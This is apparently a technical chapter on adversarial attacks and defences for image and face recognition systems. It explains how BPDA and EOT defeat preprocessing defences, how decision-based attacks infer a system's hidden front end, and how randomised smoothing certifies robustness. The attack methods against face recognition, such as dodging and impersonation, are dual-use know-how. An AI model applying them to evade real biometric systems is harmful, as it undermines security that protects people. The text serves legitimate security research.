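Some preprocessing steps give the attacker no usable gradient, an effect called gradient masking. The adversarial images still exist, but ordinary gradient-based attacks cannot find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of the problem and a way around each.

| Problem with the gradient | Typical cause | Way around it |
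|---|---|---|
| Missing or misleading | Rounding, JPEG compression | Use the gradient of a similar step |
| Different on every run | Random resizing or noise | Average over many runs |
| Vanishingly small or enormous | A purifier that runs a network many times | Rewrite the problem, or use the gradient of a similar step |

Using the gradient of a similar step is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The simplest version relies on the fact that a filter's output usually resembles its input. If *D* is the distance between embeddings that a dodger wants to increase, the attack assumes that

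∇ₓ *D*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*D*, calculated at *g*(*x*)

The attacker runs the photograph through the real filter, calculates the recogniser's gradient for the filtered image, and applies that gradient to the original photograph as if the filter had changed nothing.

Rounding to 4 bits shows why this works. Pixel values of 105 and 106 both become 102, so the true gradient is zero. If the recogniser's gradient at the rounded picture points towards a brighter pixel, BPDA raises the value in small steps, for example from 105 to 107, 109 and 111. The first two steps have no effect, but 111 rounds to 119, so the recogniser receives a change of 17 levels. Pixels that start too far from a rounding point can't cross it within the budget, but the attack works if enough others do.

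Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA must use the real filter to compute the output and replace it only to compute the gradient. Replacing it for both was much less effective or did not work at all. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

BPDA does not take much expertise to use. The toolbox that Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) describe in *advertorch v0.1* already included it, along with ready-made JPEG, bit-depth and median-filter defences to test it on.

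### Averaging over random steps

If the front end makes random changes, a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on average. If *t* is a random version of the front end and E denotes the average over all versions, then

∇ₓ E[*D*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇ₓ *D*(*t*(*x*))]

The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random versions of the image at each step. The attacker has to know what kinds of random change are possible, but not which one the system will apply. The attacks with adversarial glasses and hat stickers used the same idea, varying the object's position during optimisation.

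One defence tested by Athalye and colleagues enlarges a 299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. Its developers had tried attacks on a small, fixed set of combinations, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and considered attacking a much larger set computationally impossible. EOT doesn't need to attack the whole set at once, because it draws a new random sample at each step. It reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

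### Re-evaluations in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, without exceeding the perturbation budgets that the developers had set.

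The table shows four defences that change the image before classification.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | JPEG compression, total-variation minimisation and others | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one, using a generative model | 46% | 9% |
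| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues had recommended the input transformations partly because they were random and hard to differentiate. Combining BPDA with EOT overcame both obstacles.

The attack on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded, and the defence kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial images exist even among the pictures its generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would pass them on unchanged. Some attacks failed only because Defense-GAN's search for a matching picture is imperfect.

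The two defences that did not mask gradients trained the classifier on adversarial images, and the researchers could not push their accuracy below the claimed level. One of them still scored 47% on CIFAR-10. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier trained this way did not help further, and adding thermometer encoding lowered its accuracy from about 50% to 30%.

Gradient masking often leaves signs in a defence's own test results. A one-step attack may do better than a multi-step one, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. An attack may also fail on some images even when it can change them without limit. A dodging attack with no limit should always succeed, because it could replace the face with a plain grey square, so any failure points to a fault in the attack. In its original tests, the strongest version of thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under white-box attack, but only 67%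 on adversarial images made for another model. The white-box attacker had more information and should have done at least as well.

Developers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how to circumvent thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though their developers had tried such attacks themselves. A developer's own adaptive test is therefore weak evidence of security, although the thirteen were chosen as instructive examples and do not show that every defence fails.

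Both re-evaluations concern general image classifiers and similar models, and there seems to be no equally broad re-evaluation for face recognition. But BPDA and EOT need only a gradient from the final network, which a face recogniser provides.

### What secrecy is worth

An attacker who knows nothing about the system's internal design may still be able to send it pictures and see its answers. The method in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) starts from a heavily altered picture that fools the model, then gradually reduces the alteration while making sure the picture still fools it. Masking the model's gradients does not stop this attack because it doesn't use them.

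An unknown front end hinders such attacks. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) tested attacks on an object classifier behind several front ends and measured the length (ℓ2 norm) of the perturbation needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the average length for one attack, with and without knowledge of the front end.

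| Front end | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing from 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 4-bit colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a denoising network | 24.4 | 10.5 |

With bilinear resizing, the unaware attacker needed a perturbation seven times as long as with no preprocessing, because many test pictures differed only in ways that resizing removes. Sending more test pictures did not close the gap. The longer perturbations could still be faint. Spread evenly over a 1024-pixel picture, a perturbation of length 25.5 changes each value by less than 4 brightness levels, compared with about 2.4 for one of length 3.6 in a 224-pixel picture.

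Attackers who knew the preprocessing avoided most of the difficulty it added, although the denoising network still tripled the length of the perturbation they needed. JPEG compression and 4-bit colour made the classifier easier to attack. A likely reason is that rounding can enlarge a small change, as in the example with 105 and 111.

An attacker can often find out what preprocessing a system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues first looked for two pictures that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different answers. They then guessed the preprocessing and changed both pictures in a way that would not affect the answers if the guess was right. If either answer changed, the guess was wrong. On publicly hosted models, this took an average of 49 queries for common resizing settings, 52 for cropping, 70 for JPEG quality and 632 for any size between 200 and 800 pixels. The attacker only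 has to do this once and can then use the result for every picture.

Face recognition should be harder to probe this way because landmarks can shift when the picture changes, and the attacker has to guess the alignment template as well as the size. But most systems use one of a few templates, and a match decision gives the two different answers the method needs. The study did not include faces, so the number of queries needed is unknown.

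Some attacks work without identifying the front end. Perturbations optimised over several ways of cropping the face worked on commercial services whose front ends are secret. In malware detection, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studied Magika, which reads only selected bytes of each file. Secretly changing which bytes it reads made attacks built on the public version much less successful, but attackers restored their success rate to nearly 100% by making larger changes than the system had seen in training.

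Secrecy also gives limited protection to defences against image-scaling attacks. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most of these defences fail when a black-box attacker targets the resizing step and the classifier together.

### A face recognition contest without adaptive attacks

A competition shows how well preprocessing can work when attackers don't plan for it. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) generated altered faces with an ArcFace model and tested them on systems entered by other researchers. The winning system blurred each face before passing it to a FaceNet recogniser. The runner-up used a denoising network and an IRSE50 recogniser. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are variants of FGSM designed to transfer between models.

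| Attack | Blur and FaceNet | Denoising network and IRSE50 |
|---|---|---|
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8% | 13.9% |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.0% | 20.8% |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Grid of black lines, dodging | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Large changes to pixel values, dodging | 81.8% | 99.95% |

Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur with disrupting gradient-based perturbations. However, no team entered the same FaceNet model without the blur, so the contest results do not separate the blur's effect from the recogniser's. That model was also much more accurate on unaltered faces, with an equal-error rate of 4.1%, compared with 12.9% for the runner-up.

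None of the attacks took the blur into account, so the 6.1% can't be used to predict how well an attack that did would work. The two cruder attacks succeeded much more often, even without accounting for it. Their changes are large and visible, and neither blurring nor denoising restores a face covered by black lines.

### Preprocessing designed to resist adaptive attacks

In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) accept that attackers will know the defence, citing Kerckhoffs' principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They propose instead to undermine the assumptions behind BPDA and EOT.

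The simplest form of BPDA assumes that the front end's output is close to its input. The researchers therefore want an output that differs considerably from the input but that the classifier still labels the same way. The change should also be random, so that the attacker cannot find a better approximation, and have no gradient, so that EOT has no gradients to average. Both of their designs start with a form of compression. One then randomly resizes and pads the image, and the other randomly drops and displaces pixels.

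They report that attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT combined. The defences in the 2018 study did much worse, but these tests covered only attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer. Such attacks are harder than those for which any wrong answer will do, and dodging is closer to the easier kind. The researchers also designed the attacks themselves, as the developers of the thirteen broken defences had done.

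Their argument depends mainly on the large difference between input and output. Total-variation minimisation was also random and had no usable gradient, but its output resembled its input, and BPDA with EOT defeated it. But BPDA does not require this resemblance. An attacker could train a network to imitate the average effect of the compression and distortion, and use that network's gradient.

A large difference is harder to achieve without side effects in face recognition. A front end that moves facial features at random could make the system reject genuine users, much as misplaced landmarks do.

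### Raising the attacker's costs

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not make a system more robust if it only increases the computing time an attack needs, for example from one second to ten. This is convincing when the attacker works offline on a copy of the model and needs only one successful picture.

The operator of a live system can count and limit queries. In the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacks kept improving until they had used about 10,000 queries per picture. A login that locks after ten failures would stop such an attack very early. Adding a little random noise to each picture can also help. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which it hindered all the decision-based attacks then known.

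The operator can also watch for suspicious sequences of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* describes a defence that keeps a history of queries and checks it for signs that someone is building an adversarial image. The paper also introduces "query blinding", a type of attack designed to get past such a defence.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that some queries are riskier for the attacker than others, because a query the system recognises as bad can lead to slower service or a suspended account. Existing decision-based attacks make many such queries, which probably makes them ineffective against security-critical systems. For an impersonator trying to log in, every rejection is a bad query, and an attack that explores the border between match and no match would be rejected about half the time.

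These limits do not affect someone who builds a perturbation on a substitute model and submits it once. They also do not affect people who alter their own portraits before posting them, because those people never query the system.

### A defence with a proof

Randomised smoothing provably prevents any perturbation below a certain size from changing the answer, even one designed around the defence. The system takes a fixed input, such as an aligned crop, and makes many copies of it. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

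Verification has only two answers, match and no match, if the stored embedding stays the same. Let *p* be the share of noisy copies that get the more common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the majority answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

A share *p* of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0 for *p* = 0.5, 1.28 for *p* = 0.9 and 2.33 for *p* = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

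The proof considers the worst recogniser that could produce the observed *p*. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by its length, ‖δ‖. The most damaging case is a recogniser whose answers change along a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. The share of copies that keep the original answer then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For a perturbation of length 0.2, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 68%, so the majority answer holds. It drops to half when the length reaches 0.32. The result makes no assumption about how the attacker finds the perturbation, so it holds against BPDA and EOT too. A larger radius cannot be proved without more information about the recogniser, because for any longer perturbation, some recogniser with the same *p* would change its answer.

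The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. Changing all 37,632 values of a crop by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length √37,632 × 8/255 = 6.1, which is 19 times the certified radius. A perturbation of length 0.32 can change about 100 values by 8 levels each, or about 6,700 by one level. Changing every value by one level exceeds the certified radius.

More samples increase the radius only a little. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the operator can be 99.9% confident that *p* is above 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 0.95. Certifying a length of 6.1 would require a σ of about 1.6, even if all 100,000 copies got the same answer. That is more than 400 brightness levels, close to the noise DiffPure adds in 500 steps.

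### Adding a denoiser

Ordinary recognisers perform poorly with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining by placing a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the guarantee still holds because its proof applies to any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

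*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Unlike in DiffPure, the model runs only once per noisy copy, because repeated denoising tended to add details that were not in the original. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each method classified correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius.

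| Radius | Classifier trained on noise | Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier | Same, unaltered images without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The ordinary classifier scored 88.6% without noise. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, the method can certify a radius of at most 0.80, so it certified nothing at 1.0.

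Certification is also slow. At the reported 1.5 seconds per image, 10,000 copies would take about four hours, whereas 100,000 copies of a tiny CIFAR-10 image would take two minutes. A system can answer everyday queries with a vote of perhaps ten copies and run the full calculation only when it needs the radius.

Most of this research concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels. *Beyond Classification* (2025) notes that the original work on diffusion denoisers considered only classification. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives a similar guarantee for embeddings, but leaves the amount of computation required and other kinds of alteration to future work.

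A guarantee for faces can also come from the recogniser itself. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (2024), Paik, Kim and colleagues use networks whose output never changes by more than their input does, which limits how far a perturbation can move an embedding. Applying an existing training method to typical face recognition systems gave a guarantee against only very small perturbations, so they developed a method that gives guarantees against larger ones.

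### Why a guarantee for the crop does not cover the photograph

The guarantee applies to the crop, but an attacker usually changes the photograph. This difference matters little if the landmarks stay in place, because each crop value is a weighted sum of photograph values and the operator can calculate how much of the perturbation reaches the crop.

If the perturbation moves the landmarks, the front end also rotates, scales or shifts the face. Suppose the face moves sideways by one pixel in the crop and neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 5 levels. The shift alone changes the crop by √37,632 × 5/255 = 3.8, almost 12 times the radius of 0.32. The perturbation that caused the shift may be far smaller. The guarantee therefore no longer applies, although the recogniser might still give the right answer.

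Worn objects can add a perturbation larger than the radius without moving any landmarks. For example, glasses that change 6.5% of the crop's pixels by 24 levels add a perturbation of length 4.7.

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, says that randomised smoothing guarantees robustness to additive perturbations, meaning changes added to pixel values. *General Lipschitz* (Oseledets, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2024) certifies networks against shifts, blurring and brightness correction, but notes that combinations of such changes are harder to handle than added noise. An attack that moves the landmarks both shifts the face and perturbs its pixels.

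In principle, the operator could add the noise to the photograph before detection and take the vote over the whole system. The proof would then cover moved landmarks, since it applies to any function. But every noisy copy would have to go through the face detector, the landmark finder and the recogniser, and errors by any of them would lower *p*. The attacker would also have more values to change. In a 1024-pixel photograph, altering every value by 8 levels gives a change of length 56. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images tolerate more noise before their content is lost, which would partly offset the attacker's advantage. No published study seems to have tested this on a complete face recognition system.
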